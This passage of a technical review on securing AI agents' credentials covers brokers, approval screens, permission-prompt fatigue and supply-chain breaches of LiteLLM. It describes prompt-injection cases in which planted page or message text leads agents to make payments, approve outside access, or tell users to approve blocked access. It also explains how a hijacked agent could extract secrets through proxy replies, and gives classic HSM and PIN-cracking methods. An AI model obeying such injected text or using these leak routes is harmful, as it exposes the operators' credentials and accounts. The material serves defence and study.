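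All four attacks succeeded against the system with the broad token, and the broker stopped all four. In the simulation described earlier, the broker limited a hijacked subordinate agent based only on the task delegated to it, so adding tools to the system wouldn't increase what that agent could do.

Current agent software mostly lacks such limits. Dantuluri and Sundi tested the agent framework LangGraph and inspected the code of two others, CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three restricted delegated authority by default. They judged from MCP's specification that it offers partial protection, mainly because its tokens work only with the server they were issued for.

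The evaluation used scripted attacks and no live model, and the broker isn't yet connected to any of these frameworks. The evaluation is good evidence that the checks work as designed, but it doesn't measure how often the broker would interfere with legitimate work.

The broker also can't stop misuse that stays within the permissions granted. If the user had asked the agents to pay this month's invoices, the finance agent would have had permission to pay and might have paid a forged invoice. Presumably the broker stopped the first of the four attacks only because the test's harmful action was outside the delegated task.

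Like He and Yu's design, this one fails if the agent has another way to reach the service, such as a standing credential for payments. Someone also has to turn "summarize my invoices" into a list of permitted actions before the agents start, because a model that has already read the hostile message can't be trusted to write the list.

### What an approver needs to see

A company could have a person approve each payment. This works only if the person can tell a bad request from a good one, and the request may not contain enough information to do that.

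*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hostile text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. Several steps later, the agent asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and recipient are permitted and the file name looks harmless, so a person or broker checking only this request would find nothing wrong.

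They recommend that the approver see the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action about to happen and its combined effect, with links to the evidence. A trusted monitor should supply these facts, not the agent. For the payment in the invoice example, the screen could show:

```
Your request:  "Summarize this month's invoices"
Next action:   pay 4,800 euros to supplier 77
Effect:        money leaves the company's account today
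History:       message 12, from an outside sender, asked for
               this payment  [open message]
```

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests were harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
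| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Organizing the facts around the effect may have helped further, but only 20 people used each screen, so the difference from the log could be due to chance. This organization didn't help when the violation depended on several earlier steps, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, which is too many if each one is an irreversible payment.

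The monitor that collects the facts can also block actions without anyone's approval. In a separate test with two small models, this reduced harmful actions in 120 attacked runs from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120.

### Approval fatigue

The volunteers knew their job was to judge requests, and each made only 12 decisions. Someone who works with a coding agent all day may see hundreds of prompts, nearly all harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone proves little, since most of the commands were probably safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

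Only 13.6% of the testers rejected the command. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was announcing that auto mode would replace most of these prompts, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. But other evidence points the same way. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 people. Only three said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` lets the agent run whatever that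 script contains.

Asking more often can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this with a mathematical model of a tired reviewer, not with human data. As a rough illustration using Anthropic's figures, suppose one system asks about every dangerous action but shows so many prompts that the user catches only 5% of them. Another asks about only half of the dangerous actions, but the user is fresh and catches 17% of those. That is 8.5% of all dangerous actions, so the second system stops more of them.

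Neither percentage is good enough to rely on. Code should block everything outside the task, and people should see only the few decisions that require judgment. A sandbox can remove many of the routine prompts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox reduced prompts by 84%.

People also seem to pay more attention to plans than to single commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, though many of those users may just prefer another approach. An operator could have the user approve a plan and have the broker enforce it. The plan has to be specific, because agents can do too much within their permissions. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than asked without leaving the permitted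 workspace.

Automated checks by a model are a useful addition but still miss some dangerous actions. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, one such check, auto mode, let 17% through. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems.

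### Agents that approve access themselves

Websites ask for consent before giving another application access to an account, on the assumption that the account holder will press the button. With a browser agent, the agent may press it without any human decision. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested what happens when an agent uses the account holder's signed-in browser.

In one scenario, the user asked the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarize the next steps. A two-sentence note on the page claimed that an access review was blocking the work and told the reader to choose the "default positive option". The link led to a page for granting an outside application access to the account. In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks, and the page listed an attacker's address as the destination for billing events.

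The agents, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5, approved the access or registered the address in all 73 runs without a defense. They didn't need to read a password or cookie, because the browser was already signed in. On a real service, the access would also have outlasted the session, so a few minutes of misuse can give an attacker nearly as much as stealing the original credential would, even if that credential stays hidden.

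Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorize access and that it should not trust text on web pages. The model still approved access in 7 of 10 runs. The same instruction had reduced approvals to 1 in 10 on an earlier version of the pages, which labeled the hostile note as untrusted in the page's code and used standard consent wording. A company that tested only those earlier pages would have thought the instruction worked well.

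A check at the service was much more reliable. Before the agent started, the service received a list of the accounts, applications and addresses named in the user's task, and it rejected everything else. The agents still sent the harmful request in all 70 attacked runs, and the service rejected it every time. It also accepted the request in all 73 runs where the user had asked for that action.

The list has to be precise. In one test, the user authorized an application to access one account, but the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong account in all five runs, and the service rejected each attempt. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight of its runs. If the list had named only the application, the service would have accepted Claude's approvals.

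Hossen ran both the service and the agents, so delivering the list was easy. A company can do the same for its own applications, but an outside service would need to know that an agent is using the session and get the list through a channel that web pages can't influence. The software that produced the list also recognized only the two forms of request used in the test. A vague task such as "complete any pending setup tasks" authorizes nothing, so the user would have to repeat the request with the exact address.

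Blocking the agent didn't always end the attack. In 49 of the 53 blocked runs that involved account access, the agent's final summary told the user to approve the access as a next step. If the user followed this advice, the approval would come from the user, and the service would have no grounds to reject it. The application should therefore show the user the service's rejection directly, instead of leaving the agent to explain it.

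## Can the secret come back through the broker's answers?

An agent that isn't given a secret directly still reads the broker's answers, which may contain the secret or enough clues to work it out. Blocking forbidden requests doesn't prevent this, because an attacker needs only permitted ones.

Makers of security hardware for banks ran into this problem decades ago. In the early 2000s, researchers got keys and PINs out of hardware security modules using only commands that the manufacturers had provided.

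### Two ordinary commands that reveal a key

PKCS #11, the common interface for these devices, is meant to guarantee that a key marked "sensitive" never leaves the device in plaintext. *On the Security of PKCS #11* (Clulow, 2003) shows that two ordinary commands can break this guarantee. One, called wrapping, encrypts a key with another key so that a program can store it elsewhere or move it to a second device. The other decrypts data.

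Suppose the device holds a valuable key *A* and another key *B*. The attacker can read neither, but may use both commands:

1. The attacker has the device wrap *A* with *B*. The device returns *T* = *e*(*B*, *A*), which is *A* encrypted with *B*.
2. The attacker submits *T* as if it were ordinary data and has the device decrypt it with *B*. The device returns *d*(*B*, *T*) = *A*.

The device carries out both commands correctly. Wrapping is safe as long as nobody outside can decrypt the result, and decryption is safe as long as the data isn't a key. But the device keeps no record that *T* contains a key, so it accepts the second command.

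PKCS #11 lets a program set a key's permissions to wrap and to decrypt independently. A device can forbid a key from having both permissions at once, but Secgroup, a security research group at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, describes two ways around this rule. The attacker can create a key that may only wrap, wrap the target with it, and then change its permissions so that it may only decrypt. If the device forbids such changes, the attacker can import the same random bytes twice to create two keys with the same value, one for wrapping and one for decrypting.

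An attacker may not need the decryption command. Clulow points out that the device accepts any public key for wrapping, so attackers can supply their own and decrypt the result outside the device.

All of these attacks require a key that the device is allowed to export in encrypted form. Marking the key "unextractable" prevents them, but Clulow found other attacks that could recover even unextractable keys. In one, the attacker uses a command that combines a key with known data to create 65,536 related keys, then searches for any one of them. For DES, an older cipher with 56-bit keys, this reduces the average search from 2⁵⁵ guesses to 2³⁹. Hardware costing about $1,000 could do that in 22 hours.

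### Finding a PIN from yes-or-no answers

An answer can also reveal a secret without containing any of it. Bond and Zieliński (2003), in *Decimalisation table attacks for PIN cracking*, studied the modules that check customers' PINs for cash machines. A bank's program sends an account number and a trial PIN, and the module answers only yes or no. A dishonest programmer trying four-digit PINs one by one would need about 5,000 guesses on average, but Bond and Zieliński's attack needed 15.

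The weak point was a minor input, the decimalisation table. In a common method from IBM, the module encrypts the account number with a secret key and takes the first four digits of the result. These are hexadecimal digits, which include the letters A to F, so the module uses a table to convert them to digits on a keypad:

```
hexadecimal digit:   0123456789ABCDEF
normal table:        0123456789012345
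attacker's table:    0000000100000000
```

Many modules let the calling program supply this table. The attacker's version turns 7 into 1 and everything else into 0. If the trial PIN 0000 then matches, the customer's original PIN contains no 7, which rules out 3,439 of the 10,000 possibilities. If it doesn't match, the PIN does contain a 7, which rules out the other 6,561.

The attacker chooses each new table and trial PIN so that a yes and a no answer are about equally likely. In one sample run, the number of possible PINs fell from 10,000 to 4,096 after the first answer and to 1,695 after the second, and only one was left after 13. The worst case took 24 guesses.

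No method could do much better. If identifying a secret takes *H* bits of information and each answer provides at most *b* bits, the average number of answers *q* must satisfy

*q* ≥ *H* / *b*

For a random four-digit PIN, *H* = log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, and a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit.

Bond and Zieliński estimate that a programmer could find about 7,000 PINs in a 30-minute lunch break, compared with 24 by trying PINs in turn. An alarm for repeated wrong PINs might not go off, because the programmer could make a few guesses just before the customer enters the correct PIN and resets the count. Rejecting odd-looking tables doesn't fully work either, because one version of the attack makes only small changes to the normal table. The module must accept only tables that the bank has approved.

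Fly.io's Tokenizer once had a similar flaw. According to GitLab's *Tokenizer vulnerable to client brute-force of token secrets* (2023), an authorized client could discover a hidden token by abusing the setting that controls how the proxy formats it in a header. The advisory doesn't explain the method, but such formatting instructions can cut a string short. A client could presumably have the proxy send the first 39 characters of a 40-character token, followed by a guess at the last. The outside service would accept the request only if the guess was right. The client could then work backward through the remaining characters in the same way.

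If each character is one of 62 letters and digits, guessing the token one character at a time takes at most 62 × 40 = 2,480 requests, or about four minutes at 10 a second. Guessing the whole token at once would be hopeless. Version 0.0.1 fixed the flaw. According to the later documentation copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Tokenizer*, a client can choose only from formats listed inside the sealed secret, which is essentially what Bond and Zieliński recommended for the tables.

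### Tests of commercial devices

*Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (Bortolozzo, Centenaro, Focardi and Steel, 2010) reports tests of 17 commercial security tokens, which are small devices, such as smart cards and USB keys, that hold cryptographic keys. The team's program, Tookan, identifies which commands a token supports and builds a model of them. A second program, a model checker, searches the model for a sequence of commands that reveals a key, and Tookan then tries that sequence on the real token.

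Nine of the 17 tokens were vulnerable. The other eight were not, but their functions were severely restricted. Secgroup has also published a list of 20 products, two of them software. Every one that could wrap sensitive keys was vulnerable. For six of the 20, the first attack Tookan found was to request the key's value, which the product returned even though the standard forbids it.

The tests are too old to be good evidence about current devices, but they show how hard it was for manufacturers to offer key export safely. The interface could still be made secure without adding new cryptography, and the team demonstrated such a configuration in a software simulator.

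### How a web service can return the secret

The operator of a credential-injecting proxy usually doesn't control the service behind it, so the reply may contain things that the operator didn't expect.

Some services send back the headers they receive, which helps developers debug. OpenAI's documentation for domain secrets uses one of these services as its example. The developer approves the domain `httpbin.org` and assigns it the dummy secret `debug-secret-123`. The model is then told to call `httpbin.org/headers` with the placeholder in the `Authorization` header and report what it sees. Because the domain is approved, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the secret, and the service sends the secret back.

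OpenAI's page says raw secrets don't appear in the model's context, but doesn't say whether the proxy filters the reply. Without a filter, the model would presumably report the dummy secret. A developer can safely run the example to find out.

The tests of other products don't show how they handle a service that repeats the secret in its reply. Kenney and colleagues tested a vault with three echo services, but none was the approved host for the secret, so the vault never sent it to them. CapSeal removes credentials from replies, but none of the six scenarios that Jin and colleagues tested included a service that repeats them.

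Ordinary services seldom echo credentials on purpose, but their error messages may include them. A service that can't read a header might quote it in the error. If the key is part of the web address, as with FRED, the error might quote the whole address. A hijacked agent can send malformed requests until an error reveals the credential.

A redirect sends the client to another address. If the proxy follows it automatically and sends the same headers again, the new host receives the secret. To exploit this, an attacker would need an approved service that redirects to an address an outsider can choose, as some login pages do. The new host could belong to the attacker or be an echo service that returns the secret through the proxy. Passing the redirect back to the agent is safer, because the agent's program then makes a new request that the proxy checks from the beginning.

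Some proxies replace placeholders in request bodies as well as headers. *Proxy secrets injection* describes this for Blaxel's sandboxes, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, also replaces them in web addresses. With such a proxy, the attacker doesn't need an echo service. The coding agent can write the placeholder in a GitHub issue and then read the issue back with the real token in it. As in Clulow's attack, two ordinary operations together reveal the secret.

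An approved service may also issue new credentials. exe.dev's *Token-Mint Integrations* describes a proxy that keeps a Google service account's private key and uses it to obtain access tokens. The agent receives each token, which lasts about an hour, and calls Google directly. This design deliberately accepts the usual risks of a short-lived token. The danger is greater when an operator lets the agent obtain tokens by accident. For example, if a proxy signs a coding agent's requests with a GitHub App's private key and allows every path, the agent can request an installation token and read it in the reply.

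### Closing each route

| How the secret returns | Main defence | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The service echoes headers | Approve only exact hosts and paths that don't echo | The service may add a debugging page later |
| An error quotes the request | Return only the status code and a fixed message | The agent has less information for correcting mistakes |
| A redirect leads to another host | Refuse it, or check the new request separately | Some downloads rely on redirects |
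| The proxy fills in a placeholder in the body | Put the secret only in one fixed header | Services that expect it in the body need their own rule |
| The service issues a new key | Exclude that endpoint, or have the broker keep the key | Someone has to find every such endpoint |

Products differ in how strictly they limit where the secret can go. According to its *Secrets Handling* documentation, the sandbox tool Gondolin by default replaces placeholders with secrets in any request header, but never in the body. A hijacked agent could therefore put the placeholder in a different header that the service records and displays. E2B, which sells sandboxes, puts the secret only in the header the operator configured and overwrites any header of that name sent from the sandbox. When a service requires the secret in the body, the operator should define that part of the body in the proxy's rules so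 that the agent can't move the secret.

The list of hosts needs similar care. ExMCP, a programming library for MCP, can require an exact match on protocol, host name and port. Gondolin and Tokenizer also accept patterns, which are easy to get wrong. Tokenizer's documentation gives the example `.*\.stripe\.com$`, which covers every subdomain of `stripe.com`, including any forgotten test server that echoes requests. If the operator left out the final `$`, the pattern would also match `api.stripe.com.attacker.net`.

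Even an exact host name covers everything at that address. GitHub's issues, files and token-issuing endpoint are all at `api.github.com`, so the proxy also has to check methods and paths. A broker that can only open pull requests avoids most of this work, because the agent can't choose the path.

If the agent needs new credentials, the broker could seal each one before returning it, as Fly.io's SSOkenizer does, or keep it and return only a reference to it.

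### Why filtering the reply isn't enough

A proxy can search each reply for the secret and mask it. This is worth doing because it catches accidental leaks, but an attacker who controls the agent can often get around it.

Varlock's *Credential proxy*, documentation for a tool that runs on a developer's computer, states that the tool's filter looks only for an exact copy of the secret in uncompressed text and skips replies larger than 2 MB. The agent's program can request a compressed reply with an ordinary header, so it can always get a reply that the filter won't check. The proxy could prevent this by removing that header from requests and rejecting any reply that is compressed anyway. Novita AI's *sandbox secret* likewise offers only an attempt at filtering, and only in supported formats.

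As in logs, exact matching misses a secret that has changed form, and here the service itself may change it. Some services write `/` as `\/` in their replies, which changes any token that contains a slash. Others might return the header in Base64 or show only part of it. The proxy can check for the common encodings, but not for every possible transformation.

The agent can also split the secret. Suppose a proxy has replaced a placeholder in a file with the real token, and the service has stored the file. Many services let a client download a chosen range of bytes, so the agent can fetch the first half of the token in one request and the second half in another. Neither reply contains the complete token for the filter to match.

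Masking fragments as well would stop that attack but allow another, because what the filter masks also reveals information, like the bank module's yes or no. If it masks every four-character piece of the token, the agent can upload a list of all possible pieces, download it through the proxy and see which ones are missing. With 62 possible characters, there are about 14.8 million pieces, which would take up 74 MB, or 37 replies of 2 MB each. The agent could then use the overlaps between the missing pieces to put them in order.

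Even a filter that masks only complete secrets can reveal a password that is an ordinary word, because an agent can download a word list and see which word is masked. A 2 MB reply has room for about 220,000 eight-letter words, so the agent could test a whole dictionary for a password such as `bluebird` in a few downloads. Long random keys are safe from this attack, which is another reason to use them.

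Limiting the size of replies prevents bulk theft of data but does little to protect a secret, because secrets are short. CapSeal's sample SSH request allows 2,048 bytes of output, enough for 51 secret tokens of 40 characters each.

Restricting what the reply may contain is more effective. The pull request operation described earlier returns only a number and an address. The broker can check that the number is a whole number and build the address itself from the repository's fixed name, so an error that quotes the token can't pass through either field. Replies to general read requests are harder to restrict because the agent needs them in full, so those requests should use a separate token with as few permissions as possible.

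### Reviewing operations in combination

An operator who reviews each operation separately would approve both of Clulow's commands. The operator therefore has to consider what an agent could do by using the output of one operation as the input to another, including through files, logs and settings that the service stores in between.

A broker might offer three operations for GitHub workflows. The first copies a stored secret into the repository's settings so that a deployment job can use it. The second starts a job on a branch, and the third returns the job's log. Each is useful and returns nothing secret by itself. But if the agent can also change the job's script on that branch, it can make the job print the secret and read it in the log. GitHub masks secrets in logs, but that won't prevent this if the script changes the secret's form before printing it.

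The number of combinations grows quickly. Nine operations make 81 ordered pairs, counting an operation followed by itself, and 729 sequences of three. A person could check the pairs in a day or two, but software should check longer sequences. A general proxy to a service with 900 endpoints would have 810,000 pairs, which is a good reason to define a few narrow operations instead.

Formal analysis uses mathematics or exhaustive search to check such sequences. Delaune, Kremer and Steel (2010), in *Formal Analysis of PKCS#11 and Proprietary Extensions*, found new attacks this way and proved that some configurations were safe in their model. Such a proof covers every sequence the model allows, including ones no tester would think to try. Bortolozzo, Marchetto and colleagues, in *Secure your PKCS#11 token against API attacks!*, warn that a fix may stop the known attacks but fail against variations,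 which a model checker could find once someone adds the fix to the model.

The proof applies only to the model, though. Six products on Secgroup's list returned a key that the standard required them to protect, and a proof based on the standard would have missed this. Many models also treat a secret as either known or unknown. They wouldn't detect the PIN attack, in which the programmer learns roughly one bit at a time, unless they were designed to measure partial information. Bond and Zieliński doubt that any single method can give worthwhile assurance, because the attacks are so varied.

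Formal analysis of an agent's broker could show that it sends the secret only in one header to one host and that its replies contain only approved fields. It couldn't show what GitHub's servers do with the request, and GitHub can change those servers at any time. The operator should therefore also test the broker with a fake secret and a server designed to leak it. The server could echo headers, quote them in errors, redirect to another host and return the secret in Base64 or in two halves. Any reply that lets the tester reconstruct the fake secret would reveal a gap in the broker's defences before a real secret was at risk.

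## Does the broker become the weakest point?

Even a broker that passes all of those tests can lose its secrets if an attacker takes over its machine or slips malicious code into it. A broker could let a thief steal in one break-in what would otherwise require breaking into a company's agents one at a time. Hartman accepts this objection. The draft lists eleven threats and rates only one critical, the compromise of the component that handles credentials.

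People who favor brokers reply that one small program is easier to defend than many agents. An agent reads text from strangers, installs packages and runs unreviewed code, while a broker does only a few fixed things.

Suppose 50 agents each hold one key, and each has a 2% chance of losing it in a given year. The company loses one key a year on average, and the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. If the company moves all 50 keys to a broker with a 1% annual chance of compromise, the average loss falls to half a key a year, but a thief who succeeds gets all 50. Some companies might reasonably prefer the smaller, more frequent losses.

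This calculation treats the thefts as independent, which makes spreading the keys out look safer than it is. A company's agents usually run much the same software, so one malicious package can reach all of them.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that many companies put between their programs and the AI models they use. It holds the keys for each model provider and adds the right one to each request. It can also act as a broker for other tools. LiteLLM's *May Townhall Updates* describes a feature that keeps users' OAuth tokens at the gateway and adds them to outgoing calls, so the agent's program never receives them.

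The attack began with Trivy, a popular vulnerability scanner. According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's build system installed it automatically, and it stole the tokens LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Five days later, the group used those tokens to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

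LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. They searched each computer for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and tokens for Kubernetes, a system for running containers. They encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's. The second version ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that this led to its discovery, because each copy started another Python process, which started another copy, until one user's machine ran out of memory and he looked for the cause.

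In August, the security firm Hudson Rock analyzed a 153 GB archive of stolen data containing 433,909 files and linked 118,829 dumps from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* reports that CloudSEK, another security firm, counted more than 2,500 exposed organizations but stressed that exposure doesn't prove an attacker got into their systems. SOCRadar (2026) adds that the exposure began before the 40-minute window, so the archive may include secrets stolen earlier in the campaign.

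The March attack is better evidence for moving secrets away from ordinary code than against collecting them in a broker, although Hartman cites it as an example of what happens when one process holds many credentials. Anyone running the official gateway image escaped, because the image uses fixed versions of its packages. The stolen files that researchers describe came largely from build machines, where secrets were in environment variables and files next to ordinary code.

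### LiteLLM again, October 2026

A second attack came closer to what critics of brokers fear. In May, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company removed the file but didn't revoke the key. The tool opened pull requests, like the coding agent in the running example. *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that it used a GitHub token with unlimited scope, belonging to the organization's owner. On 10 October, an attacker used the master key to extract that token and gained control of every LiteLLM repository.

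On 21 October, the attacker used LiteLLM's own release system to publish a malicious version, which was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to the security firm Wiz. This time the official gateway images also contained the malware, which searched the gateway's database for stored provider keys. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could be used to run. No affected organization has publicly confirmed a breach.

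Both the internal tool and the gateway show how much harm concentrating credentials can do, but neither is a good test of the reply about small programs. LiteLLM also translates requests between providers, balances traffic, tracks spending and serves a web interface, all of which add code to defend. And a token limited to pull requests in one repository would not have given the attacker access to the release system.

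### Hugging Face, 2024

An earlier case involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and small applications called Spaces, and stores the keys that Spaces often need for other services. In its 2024 *Space secrets leak disclosure*, the company reported unauthorized access to the Spaces platform and said it suspected that someone had read some of the stored secrets. It revoked the Hugging Face tokens it found among them. It couldn't revoke keys issued by other companies, so it advised users to replace those. SC Media reports that Hugging Face also removed organization-wide tokens and added a key management service for Spaces secrets.

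As Kenney and colleagues point out, the notice doesn't establish that an attacker copied or used every secret, and no model revealed anything. More importantly, neither Hugging Face nor LiteLLM offers a comparison with a setup that spreads the same secrets across separate agents. News reports also leave out the brokers that nobody broke into. The incidents show that attackers target such systems, but not that brokers increase the total number of stolen secrets.

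### Limiting what a takeover exposes

Hartman's draft separates the policy component, which makes decisions, from the component that holds secrets. The policy component has to interpret requests from agents that may be hijacked, so an attacker is likely to find a flaw there. Such a flaw wouldn't directly reveal credentials, because the policy component can't access them. The draft also forbids pasting text from a request into policy rules, since that would let an agent write part of a rule. Hartman considers the remaining risk of such an attack low if developers implement this correctly.

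An attacker who takes over the policy component can still approve requests. If they also hijack the agent, they could obtain short-lived tokens for anything the broker's credentials allow, but not the long-lived keys.

The separation protects less against a takeover of the delivery component. Hartman lists it as a defence against this, but an attacker who controls that component can already reach the secret store without an approval, so only the store's own access rules limit them. The store could check the signed approval itself before releasing a secret, but the draft doesn't require this.

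The delivery component wipes each secret from memory as soon as it has created a token, so it holds plaintext only briefly. Suppose a broker stores one token for each of 400 tenants, uses each token once an hour, and keeps it in plaintext for 50 milliseconds per use. Memory then holds a plaintext token for 400 × 24 × 0.05 = 480 seconds a day, so a copy made at a random moment has about a 0.6% chance of containing one. If the broker kept all the tokens in memory, any copy would contain all 400. But an attacker who can watch the memory for a full hour gets all 400 either way. Hartman calls this remaining risk irreducible, and CircleCI's attacker exploited it by taking keys from a running process.

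If each tenant has its own wrapping key, a thief who steals one key can decrypt only that tenant's tokens, and the company can disable the key without stopping everyone else's agents. This doesn't help if the attacker takes over a broker process that is allowed to use every key. To limit that damage, the company could run 20 copies of the broker, each with access to 20 tenants' keys, so that a takeover of one would expose 5% of the tokens. All 20 would still run the same code, so the company should install updates on one or two copies first. Hartman requires hosted brokers to isolate customers from each other, but none of the eleven threats covers a failure to do so.

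Someone with administrator rights on the broker's machine can get around these protections by reading the broker's memory or replacing its program. Jin and colleagues exclude such an attacker from CapSeal's basic design. They describe an extension that runs the broker in a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that keeps a program's memory unreadable even to the operating system. The processor can also sign a fingerprint of the program, and a key service can withhold keys from a broker with the wrong fingerprint.

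The fingerprint identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline built and signed the malicious October release. An operator who approved that release's fingerprint during a routine update would have given the malware the keys.

The last defence is a log that neither component can change. Attackers have good reason to remove evidence. In October, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the attacker used one engineer's account to delete records of the release, which left investigators with less to work from. Hartman's draft stores the log in a separate system that only accepts new entries, and links each entry to the one before it:

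*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, H is a function that computes a short fingerprint, and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint. If someone changes an old entry, every later fingerprint stops matching. An attacker who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company should regularly copy the latest fingerprint somewhere else. Hartman lists the remaining risk as an attacker taking over both the broker and the log. The draft includes linked fingerprints only in its most advanced tier, though they take very little work to add.

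A log is mainly useful after a theft. For an earlier warning, Hartman also has the operator put fake credentials in the store. No legitimate task needs them, so any attempt to fetch one is a reason to end the session immediately.

### Why the network has to force traffic through the broker

If only an environment variable directs an agent's traffic to the broker, a hijacked agent can remove the variable and connect to GitHub directly. Hartman compares this with cloud access security brokers, products that companies place between their employees and online services. Experience with those products showed that blocking direct connections on the network works better than relying on software on the user's device to send traffic through the broker.

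A direct connection can be dangerous even if the agent has no credential, because the attacker can supply one. The hostile comment in the running example could contain a token for the attacker's own GitHub account and tell the agent to push the private source code there. On a direct connection, that token would work. A proxy that overwrites the authorization header would replace it with the operator's token, which has no permission to push to the attacker's repository.

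The operator can block the agent's direct route with firewall rules, or intercept its traffic with a separate program that checks each request. The draft also suggests making the network's address lookup return the broker's address instead of GitHub's. Changing the lookup isn't enough on its own, because an agent can connect to a numeric address without looking it up.

Hartman's draft prefers short-lived tokens that agents use directly with the service, which conflicts with its advice to block direct connections to services that the broker covers. An operator who issues tokens could send the agent's calls through a program that accepts only tokens from the broker, but the tokens would then lose much of their advantage over a proxy.

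Forced routing works only if the agent can't find another usable credential. Hartman warns about environment variables, configuration files and the memory of other programs on the same machine. A developer who once signed in with `gh` may have left a token with access to every repository.

Cloud machines have a less visible source of credentials, an internal address called the metadata service, where programs can often request a token for the machine's own account. If that account can read the secret store, an agent that reaches the address can download all the secrets without the broker. Kenney and colleagues tested this in Corvic's sandbox, where requests to Amazon's and Google's metadata services both timed out. They describe this as evidence about that run, not proof of isolation. Anyone deploying a broker should repeat the test from inside the agent's sandbox.

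Comparing the broker's log with the service's log can reveal a bypass that the network rules missed:

```
broker   10:42:07   pull request opened   example/app
GitHub   10:42:07   pull request opened   example/app
GitHub   10:43:51   branch deleted        example/app
```

The broker has no record of the deletion. If no person made the deletion, it was made with a credential used outside the broker, and the company should find and revoke that credential.

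### What happens when part of the broker fails

An operator has to decide in advance whether an outage stops agents (failing closed) or lets them continue without the usual checks (failing open). Hartman requires the broker to fail closed in almost every case.

| What is down | What happens |
|---|---|
| Policy component | No new credentials, because nothing can check the request |
| Delivery component or secret store | No new credentials, because nothing can create them |
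| Log | No new credentials, because there would be no record of their use |
| Human approval service | Routine requests continue, and riskier ones fail |
| Identity service | No new agent sessions, but existing ones continue until their certificates expire |

Each required component makes an outage more likely. If the policy component, delivery component, store and log each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all four work at once 99.6% of the time (0.999⁴). The resulting downtime is about 35 hours a year, compared with about nine for a single component.

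Small faults can also become large outages. In April 2026, LiteLLM's gateway froze for 30 to 120 seconds when its database stopped responding, because its reconnection code blocked everything else. Kubernetes treated the gateway as crashed and killed it. In September, code for masking credentials in the gateway's records of failed calls had a bug that roughly doubled the size of those records with each retry. When another database was unreachable, one customer's gateway process grew to 61 GB of memory, and the operating system repeatedly killed processes across the customer's servers.

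After a few hours like that, an engineer may put a working key in an environment variable to get the agents running again and forget to remove it. Hartman lists such undocumented bypasses as a threat and describes the remaining risk as a matter of governance, which technology can't fully solve. Pressure to weaken controls can also arise without an outage. Earlier in the week of LiteLLM's October attack, the company loosened its release rules so that two engineers could ship fixes every day, as IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports. Previously, only an account tied to one office laptop could publish a release. Under the new rules, any two engineers could publish one together, and the attacker had tokens for two of them.

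An official emergency route gives staff less reason to invent their own. In the draft, two people must authorize emergency access, which bypasses the policy component but is still logged. The access expires after 30 minutes by default, and the company must review it afterwards. October's attack suggests that both people should confirm with physical security keys, because one attacker can use two stolen tokens.

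The draft's emergency route bypasses only the policy component, so it doesn't help when the store, the delivery component or the log is down. The minimal version of the design requires failing closed but omits the emergency route, so a small team using that version would lose access to its secrets during an outage and have no approved way around it. The team could keep a separate read-only credential offline for emergencies, under the same two-person rule, and replace it after each use.

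### Local, self-hosted and provider-run brokers

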